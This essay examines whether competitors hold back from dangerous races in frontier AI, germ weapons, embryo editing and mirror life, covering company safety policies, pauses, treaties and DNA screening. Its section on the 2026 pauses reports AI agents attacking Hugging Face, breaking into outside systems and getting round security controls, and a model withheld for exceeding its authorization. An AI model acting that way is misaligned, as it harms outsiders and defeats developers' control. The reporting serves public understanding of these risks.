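Armies buy much of their AI from private companies, so a company can also try to limit how they use it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, a narrower objection than opposing them outright.

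President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the agreement included the same two limits, though critics doubted that its wording was as strict. Anthropic went to court over the government's actions.

Anthropic therefore held back alone and lost the business to a competitor that at least claimed to accept the same restriction. Anthropic could bear the loss. In August, Reuters cited a source who put its annualized revenue at more than $65 billion by the end of July. A company that depended mainly on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

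### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 drops that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead publishes safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

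The change had a precedent in a footnote to the October 2024 version, where Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger.

OpenAI has a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of some measures might depend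 on whether other companies adopted them.

How much danger one more poorly protected model adds depends on how the harm would happen. Suppose a rival has released a model with a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe. If the danger is misuse, and everyone who would misuse a second model can already misuse the first, the second adds nothing. But if the danger is loss of control, each system may escape independently of the other, and a second model with its own 10% risk raises the total to 19%. The companies' reasoning is therefore fairly good for misuse but poor for loss of control, which Harari now worries about most.

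Anthropic's new condition is also weak because a company that pauses only when it is well ahead will keep going when the race is close. When everyone's capability is public, close races are the most dangerous ones in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If every leading company adopted the condition, none would pause while they were level.

The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, it may only leave the field to careless ones. It would lose its income, its best researchers, and its influence over how other companies and governments treat safety. This argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for the company making it, and almost any developer that thinks itself more careful than the rest could use it as an excuse. The argument also implies that the old pledge may never have been credible. A company that promises to pause gives up nothing until it has to stop,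 and Anthropic rewrote its promise as competition grew and its models became more powerful.

### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work after security incidents. In July, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into outside organizations' systems during badly configured tests.

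| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests, and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
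| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's wider pause in September followed further incidents in which its agents got round security controls. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

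OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models, including Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek in August. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first.

The August pause does not seem to have set OpenAI back much. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and four days later Astra was tied for first place with Fable 5.1 on an index of many tests from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. OpenAI had therefore paused without an obvious lead over its closest competitor. Anthropic's February policy would not have required a pause in that position.

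OpenAI lost more ground in September. By the end of the month, two newer Anthropic models had passed Astra on the index, with scores of 58 and 56 against 53, and OpenAI had withdrawn the successor that might have matched them. OpenAI had already fallen behind Opus 5.5 before the late-September pause, but the pause made catching up harder. Its revenue does not seem to have suffered at first. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, up from more than $40 billion in reports six weeks earlier.

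Nobody has shown that one company paused because another had. Anthropic stopped some of its training around the same time as OpenAI, but it had had incidents of its own. Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed to safety and security concerns. A common cause explains these events at least as well as imitation does.

The pauses are still evidence against the strongest version of Harari's argument, in which no competitor dares to slow down. They are weaker evidence against a milder version, in which competitors ignore harm to others, because the companies were partly protecting themselves. An AI system that attacks outsiders can bring its developer lawsuits, lost customers and official investigations, and by September both a US senator and the Federal Trade Commission were looking into OpenAI's conduct. Companies would have much less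 reason to pause over a danger that had not yet caused a visible incident.

### Amodei's essay and the answers to it

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that across the industry, AI systems were starting to help build their own successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

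Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), however, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's delay as an example of a company handling the problem itself.

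OpenAI's promise is the clearest case of one company following another's restraint. This restraint requires little sacrifice, since an on-site evaluator need not delay anything. But evaluators could make later steps easier by showing each company what the others are doing, the kind of disclosure Fudenberg and Koh's model supports.

Coordinating speed is harder. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, so companies would probably want the government's permission first. The proposal also invites suspicion because a slowdown favors whoever is ahead. Anthropic was level with OpenAI when Amodei made the proposal, and ten days later it launched Opus 5.5 and took the lead. The launch is consistent with a company that will slow down only if the others do, but also with one that simply wants to win.

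On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation of AI safety, according to Reuters. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma have good reason to want such regulation, because a law can remove the advantage of being careless. Large companies may also welcome rules that smaller competitors would struggle to afford.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump did not want such a law. In mid-September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and on 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI and signed a White House accord on superintelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

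The accord provides for supervision of AI development through internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it does not limit the speed of development. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit explained in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (2026). On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

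The accord could still help a little. Its terms are the same for Meta and Anthropic, so a company that pays for an auditor can expect its main American competitors to pay for one too. But Anthropic's February policy shows that a company can rewrite a voluntary promise under competitive pressure, and the accord has no penalty for doing so. It also does not apply to any Chinese developer.

China regulates AI more heavily in some respects. Since 2023, companies have had to register many public chatbots with the authorities and assess their security, with much of the focus on political content. New rules on AI that imitates human company took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reported that two of the country's largest technology companies would withdraw features as a result. Beijing imposed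 these restrictions on its own companies without waiting for Washington to do the same.

However, the rules govern only what companies may offer to the public, so companies are free to train more capable models. This fits Beijing's greater interest in applications than in superintelligence, but it also means Beijing has not yet had to choose between safety and keeping up at the frontier. Both governments have agreed to talk about the dangers of advanced AI, but neither has yet required its leading developers to slow down. Chinese companies kept releasing stronger models while OpenAI's were on hold.

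## Bioengineering: weapons, edited embryos and mirror life

Governments and scientists have held back in biology several times, sometimes without waiting for others to do the same. The rewards for being first to make a germ weapon, an edited baby or a new kind of bacterium are very different, but Harari treats bioengineering in his speech as one technology that each country feels it must master before its rivals.

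### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). The American programme had just begun to succeed, after 25 years of work, when President Nixon ended it on 25 November 1969. Three months later he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years but kept researching defences.

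One of the official reasons was that such weapons are unpredictable. Diseases take days to appear, the weather affects where the germs go, and an epidemic can spread back to the attacker's own troops. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire also recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would respond with its nuclear weapons. Nixon had a selfish reason, too, to want germ weapons to disappear everywhere. They cost far less than nuclear weapons, so they could have given many poorer countries a means of mass killing that only a few states then had.

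Nixon preferred to hold back even if the Soviet Union did not, so in the payoff table S was greater than P. Most governments seem to have reached a similar view. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that biological weapons have not spread the way many commentators feared. Secrecy also makes them a poor deterrent, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

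### The convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its almost 190 members promise not to develop, make or keep biological weapons, but may use the same germs and equipment for peaceful purposes, including defence. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can use its veto.

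The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

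Many people in the programme believed Nixon's renunciation was a trick. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were hiding their own programme. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, reported in 2000 that the United States had used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of a secret American programme.

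Alibek changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the former American weapons sites and found no evidence of an active programme. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted the delegation to report that one existed. General LeMay had reacted similarly to the U-2 photographs. Inspections can correct an honest mistake, but they are much less effective when an organization's budget depends on it.

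The Soviet case supports Harari on one point, since the Soviet Union did not follow when the United States held back. But the United States does not seem to have lost anything by holding back first. The Soviet Union gained no obvious military advantage from its germ weapons, and the people known to have died from them lived in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city.

The American government still accuses Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes, and Russia makes similar accusations against the United States. In October 2026 Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian foreign ministry told a UN committee that laboratories in Ukraine had developed components of biological weapons with the Pentagon's help, and might still be doing so. Russia has not proved this claim. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as part of a years-long disinformation campaign.

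### Why germ weapons are hard to inspect

Unlike a missile silo, which has only one use, a tank for growing bacteria can produce vaccine, animal feed or a weapon. A military laboratory that studies anthrax to defend against it also needs real anthrax. The treaty therefore forbids certain purposes more than certain objects. Because living germs multiply, a country doesn't need a large stockpile that a satellite could photograph. Its staff could also clean a suspicious building before inspectors arrived.

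The problem is worse when cheating is rare, because most accusations can then be false. Suppose inspectors visit 5,000 laboratories, five of which are secretly making weapons. The inspectors recognize half of the guilty laboratories and wrongly suspect 2% of the innocent ones. They would accuse about 100 innocent laboratories and two or three guilty ones, so only about 2.4% of their accusations would be right.

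Inspections work much better with a good tip. If a defector such as Pasechnik had already put the chance that a particular laboratory was guilty at 50%, and the same inspectors then found it suspicious, that chance would rise to 96%.

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept routine visits to them, and submit to an investigation if another member accused them of cheating. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials said the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose defence research and commercial secrets. Supporters thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating more difficult and expensive.

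The American objection was reasonable for routine visits but weaker for investigations that follow an accusation. The American government also had embarrassing secrets. That September, The New York Times revealed that American defence researchers had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how it worked. The researchers considered this legal, but the United States would probably not have accepted the same explanation from Russia.

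### Five working days left

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and put verification back on the agenda. By late August 2026 they had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, some of it provisionally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last session is scheduled for 7–11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The members then have to decide what to do with the group's recommendations at a conference in 2027.

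Agreement is further away than the 93.5% figure suggests. Members accept each paragraph only provisionally, pending agreement on the whole report, and the group works by consensus. Its chair had also set aside some of the hardest questions, including when future bodies would need consensus. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that members remain divided over transfer controls. Some want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful work, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that could help make a weapon.

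Even if the group succeeds in December, the convention would still have no inspectors. The draft would create one body to advise on new science and another to help members with peaceful uses of biology, but on verification it mainly lists possible topics for future discussion. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that if the group failed, the process might "implode" and years of work would be lost.

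Governments' positions on verification are mixed. China said in November 2025 that it wanted a binding protocol with effective verification, CBW Events reported. Most members broadly support the draft, but Russia and Iran have objected in recent sessions. President Trump surprised other governments in September 2025 by proposing an AI system to verify the convention. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to the Carnegie Endowment, but The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* notes that parts of the speech were unscripted and may not have had the support of the responsible agencies. The United States held a meeting in December to discuss the proposal, but many aspects remained unresolved, according to CBW Events. The American delegation was still questioning the words "legally binding" the following August.

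AI might help inspectors compare trade records, scientific papers and satellite pictures, but they would still legally need a country's permission to enter. An accused government would also not readily accept an AI system's findings if nobody could explain how it reached them, particularly if a rival had built the system.

### Screening orders for DNA

Terrorists have less reason than states to worry about retaliation, and a treaty between governments does not bind them. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, although it had money and trained scientists. One way to keep such groups from succeeding is to check who buys synthetic DNA, which laboratories can order online. A supplier compares each order with sequences from dangerous germs and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer before deciding whether to make the DNA.

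Screening orders for synthetic DNA costs money, causes delays and sometimes means turning customers away. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that firms that skip screening may win the business. He wants Congress to make it compulsory. The situation is close to a prisoner's dilemma between companies, and many of them are asking for a law to end it.

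One lax supplier is more dangerous here than one careless laboratory in the earlier example of 20 laboratories. Making 19 of the 20 laboratories safe removes about 95% of the risk, because an accident at the remaining one is no more likely than before. But a terrorist can choose his supplier, so if he knows which of 20 suppliers does not screen, screening by the other 19 does not stop him.

This changes if suppliers report suspicious orders. Suppose he doesn't know which supplier is lax and tries them in random order, and each refusal has a 50% chance of leading the police to him before he tries the next. He will then reach the lax supplier only about 10% of the time. Careful suppliers can therefore offer some protection even when another is lax, as long as they report suspicious orders and someone acts on the reports.

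On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that turned earlier voluntary guidance into a condition of federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main points:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen orders, verify their customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years.
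- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test whether suppliers meet them.
- A violation can cost an institution its funding at once and exclude it for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It covers new machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, and these machines will have to refuse jobs that a screening system has not authorized. But it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further doubts from scientists interviewed by *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that many machines already in use could still be misused and that the policy applied only in the United States. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get enough money.

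Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend the rules to every supplier. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks they could have an effect abroad even without a treaty. A foreign company that wanted American customers would have to screen its orders, much as a foreign AI company has to follow European rules to sell in Europe. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures. Suppliers with no customers in any of these places would have little reason to comply.

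### He Jiankui and the law on edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors could already safely prevent him from passing it on. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural variant known to protect people from HIV, and He's data suggested that some of the girls' cells might have escaped editing.

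Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and China punished He rather than rewarding him for being first. A Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, by which time a third edited child had been born. In 2021, China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

The law in 70 countries rules out heritable editing, according to Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues gave the same number, plus five countries whose bans had possible exceptions, and found no country that expressly allowed it. The rules still differ a good deal:

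| Country | Position on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|
| China | A crime since 2021. |
| Britain | A crime, although scientists with a licence may edit embryos for research. |
| United States | Since 2015 Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications, through a clause that it has to renew. |
| South Africa | Research guidelines of 2024 seemed to open the door, but critics said that the country's health law still forbade it. |

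Many other countries have no clear rule. National laws also don't settle what happens to citizens who travel abroad for treatment, and a state can hardly exclude a child whose genome was edited abroad.

### Would a country gain by going first?

Harari's imaginary government edits babies because it fears its rivals will do so first. For a few inherited diseases, such as Huntington's, one faulty gene causes the illness and a single correction might prevent it. That would help the families but give the state no military advantage. Traits that a state might want for strategic reasons, such as intelligence, depend on upbringing and on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects. Even height, which is easy to measure, is linked to about 12,000 variants, according to a study of more than five million people. Many variants affect several traits, so an edit that improved one trait could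 worsen another.

Results would also take a generation. Suppose a country edits one baby in ten, and each grows up to be 10% more productive, which is far beyond anything scientists can do now. After 30 years, the edited workers would be in their twenties, an age range that covers roughly ten of the 45 working years from 20 to 64. About 2.2% of all workers would therefore be edited, and output per worker would be about 0.2% higher. A rival would have had three decades to notice, check whether the children were healthy, and copy whatever worked.

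So the gain from racing alone, T, is at most slightly greater than R. A government that went first would also be experimenting on its country's children. In a race to superintelligence, by contrast, a lead of months might matter.

In 2025 the geneticist Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated in *Nature* that changing a fairly small number of genetic variants could greatly reduce a person's risk of some common diseases. Their calculation assumed that scientists could identify which variants cause disease and edit many of them safely, which they cannot do yet. If that became possible, a country might want the technique to lower its health costs, but would have little reason to stop its rivals from using it too.

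Governments could nevertheless act on a false belief. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had tested members of its armed forces in the hope of creating biologically enhanced soldiers. He published no evidence, and China denied it. If he meant editing the genes of adults, that would at least work faster than editing embryos.

Parents are more likely than states to race to edit embryos. If a few wealthy families bought a real advantage for their children, others might feel they had to follow, even if they disliked the idea. This fits Harari's 2019 fear of a biological elite better than his speech about rival governments. A country could do a lot about it alone, by banning the procedure or making it available to everyone.

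### Companies in search of permissive countries

The pressure on national laws comes mostly from start-ups. In 2025 reporters identified three American companies that wanted to edit embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, according to Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Tie told NPR that the aim was to prevent inherited diseases (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). Origin's laboratory in New York tests gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by affected families, and is still far from being able to attempt a pregnancy.

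Companies may do such laboratory work in the United States, but they cannot lawfully use the embryos to start a pregnancy there. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, whose backers include Sam Altman, had been looking at places that might allow the procedure, including the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it was still studying whether editing could be safe. It is still uncertain where any of these companies would treat its first patients.

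Companies that want to edit embryos have a precedent for going abroad to avoid rules at home. In 2016 the New York fertility doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy with DNA from three people, after replacing faulty DNA in the mother's egg. American rules stood in his way, so he transferred the embryo to the mother in Mexico. Such a company needs only one willing country, whose government might host it just for the fees and medical tourists, even if it feared no rival.

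Technical progress will make it more tempting to look for a host country. In June 2026, researchers led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported that they had edited early embryos by changing single letters of DNA instead of cutting both strands. They detected none of the chromosome damage that his group had found with the older method in 2020. Hurt (2026) reports in *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* that their paper had not yet passed peer review and that they considered clinical use premature.

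In 2019 a group of scientists that included two pioneers of CRISPR gene editing, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called for a moratorium of perhaps five years on clinical use, after which each nation could decide for itself. In May 2025 three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. These calls have no legal force, but they can make it harder for a company to hire embryologists, because scientists who ignore them may have trouble finding work or publishing afterwards. A country that wanted a stronger deterrent could make it an offence for its citizens to take part in such work abroad.

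### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

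In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. The warning came with a technical report of 299 pages. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains the reasoning:

1. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror germ.
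2. The viruses and other organisms that keep natural bacteria in check would have the same difficulty.
3. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients that it could use, but a robust one might find enough to live on.
4. If it escaped, it could infect people, animals and plants, and nobody might be able to remove it from the environment.

Each step is plausible, but no one can test the whole chain without making the organism. British scientific advisers have noted that the reversed molecules that help a mirror bacterium evade the immune system may also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General nevertheless warned in 2026 that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic in some scenarios.

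The scientists who signed the warning gave up something. Several had seen a mirror organism as a long-term goal, and Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a large American grant to work towards a mirror cell. According to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, the pause has held so far. The article puts this down to five conditions, some of which are missing in the other two cases:

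| Condition | Mirror life | Embryo editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field agrees that nobody could contain the harm | Largely | No, harm would begin with individual children | No |
| No commercial money behind the dangerous step | Yes | No, start-ups have investors | No, companies spend hundreds of billions |
| A community small enough to coordinate | Yes | Partly, but fertility clinics are numerous | Partly, with few leaders and many followers |
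| No state has staked its position on being first | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, at least for the United States |
| Pioneers willing to abandon the work | Yes | Some support a pause | Few, and many who warn of the danger continue |

*Mint* suggests that all five were necessary, but one success is not enough to show that. Embryo editing is a useful comparison because companies have entered the field even though no state seems to be racing. This suggests that money can break down restraint without rivalry between governments.

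For anyone who accepts the warning, not making a mirror bacterium is the best choice even if a rival carries on, as in the worked example when C was above 3.75. Holding back therefore does not require trusting the rival. Scientists could get most of the expected benefits from mirror molecules, which do not reproduce and may make longer-lasting medicines. The possible loss from a mirror bacterium is enormous and would fall on its maker too.

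That may change as the work gets easier. Making a mirror cell today would require major advances and large investments, so persuading a few groups and their funders is enough. In 20 years many laboratories might be able to make one, and some might not believe the warning. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) finds that prevention is harder than the near-unanimity among experts suggests. One difficulty is that research on useful mirror molecules can also bring a mirror cell closer, so scientists have to decide which steps to forbid.

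Proposals for lasting limits include refusing to fund work on mirror organisms, controlling orders for the unusual materials they would need, and restricting the help that AI systems can give. In July 2026 RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life, and scientists and regulators discussed the problem in Singapore that September. Governments have not yet agreed on a binding ban. A ban should be easier to get now than later, because it would not currently force any company to close or any product to be cancelled.

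### The biotechnology race between the United States and China

There is commercial rivalry in ordinary biotechnology, but not in mirror life. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, warned that China was close to overtaking the United States after treating the field as a priority for 20 years. It said the United States had about three years to respond and asked for at least $15 billion of public money over five years. Its fears included military uses of biology and Chinese control over medicines. It also wanted simpler regulation so that new products could reach the market faster.

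In 2022 China's government published its first five-year plan for the "bioeconomy", covering medicine, farming, materials made by living cells, and biosecurity. It also restricts foreign access to Chinese genetic data. Large Western drug companies now buy the rights to many medicines first developed in Chinese laboratories.

Some of the American concerns are well founded. A country that depends on a rival for antibiotics is vulnerable in a war. China also uses genetic technology in ways that should worry its own citizens. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the authorities in Xinjiang were collecting DNA from millions of residents, sometimes during what officials presented as free health checks.

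Still, medicine isn't much like a race. If a Chinese company cures a cancer, American patients can benefit, and American companies that lose sales can build on its discovery. Separating the two countries' biotechnology industries would also be expensive. In a 2024 survey of 124 biotechnology companies by BIO, an American trade association, 79% had at least one contract or product with a Chinese manufacturer, and companies said that finding replacements could take up to eight years. Congress nevertheless passed a law in December 2025 that restricts federal business with some Chinese biotechnology companies and their customers.

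The military side is closer to a security dilemma, because research on defences against a disease looks much like research on using it as a weapon. A 2017 textbook from China's National Defence University discussed biology as a future field of warfare. This shows that Chinese officers were thinking about the subject, as American officers were, but it is not evidence of a weapons programme. Without inspections, each government has to judge the other's laboratories mostly by what it thinks the other intends.

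Rivalry has also begun to affect work on safety. Scientists from Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University helped write the Tianjin guidelines, voluntary principles to discourage the misuse of biology. According to CBW Events, in August 2026 the American delegation in Geneva proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned the guidelines from the working group's report. China, which had earlier wanted members to endorse them, said that "acknowledge" was the weakest wording it could accept.

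Competition with China, however, has so far not prevented support in Washington for DNA screening. Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced the Senate's screening bill in January 2026, said it would secure American leadership in biosecurity, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Screening slows American suppliers only a little, and the largest suppliers want the law.

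## The case for getting there first

Senator Cotton wants America to lead in biosecurity, but many people have a more ambitious goal for AI. They reject Harari's claim that humanity loses no matter who wins, and argue that if a dictatorship might get superintelligence first, a free country has to beat it.

### The argument for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China was still in the race. He expected superintelligence about a year after AGI, according to the forum post *Summary of Situational Awareness*, and feared that a Chinese victory could lead to a lasting totalitarian world regime.

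Later that year Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would pressure other countries with its military superiority and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until even its rivals were better off accepting its terms.

The reasoning has four steps:

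1. Someone will build powerful AI in any case.
2. A free society would use the power better.
3. A large lead gives the leader time to make AI safe.
4. Strength brings rivals to the negotiating table.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argued in August 2026 for extending the American lead to gain time for managing risks and more leverage in talks. President Trump put the case more bluntly, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

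Someone will surely keep building better AI, since there is so much money in it, but it is less certain that anyone will build superintelligence. The companies closest to it are American, and there is little sign so far that Beijing is racing them to build it. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misjudge Beijing's capabilities. The forum post *Against Aschenbrenner* adds that presenting AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely.

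### How much time a lead buys

Estimates of the American lead in AI vary widely. In a clip on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially". The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites an index that puts Anthropic's best model just 2.7% ahead of its Chinese counterpart. The lead is better measured in months, because a gap in scores is a poor guide to how long it would take to close.

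ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. It adds two months because American companies often hold back their best models for longer. Raschka gives a much lower figure of 93 days for the best open-weight model, which is Chinese.

If Chinese companies keep up their speed, a seven-month lead gives American companies about seven months of extra time. American companies could stop for seven months or work at half speed for 14 before Chinese companies drew level, giving up seven months of progress either way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but the present lead is too short to provide that.

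Chinese companies might not keep up their speed, however. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese companies close about half of that gap by distillation, which means training on the output of American models. A complete American halt would leave them nothing new to copy, so on these figures Chinese companies might need up to 13 months to catch up.

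By the same estimate, American companies could give up a lot of computing power without losing the lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth a little over three months. Halving their computing power would then cut a seven-month lead to about four months. ChinaTalk concludes that moderate limits would use up some of the lead but probably not all of it.

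### Would the leader spend it on safety?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose rivals are far behind can be careful without losing the race. But no single company holds the American lead over China. OpenAI and Anthropic are often nearly level, so if either slowed down alone, it would fall behind the other long before it fell behind China. They could use the national lead for safety only if they agreed to slow down together or the government made them. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that if one major developer refused, the risk would remain almost as high.

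The record of devoting resources to safety is mixed. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It closed the team in 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* cites a report that the company never kept the promise. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are better evidence, though they came only after its agents had attacked outsiders.

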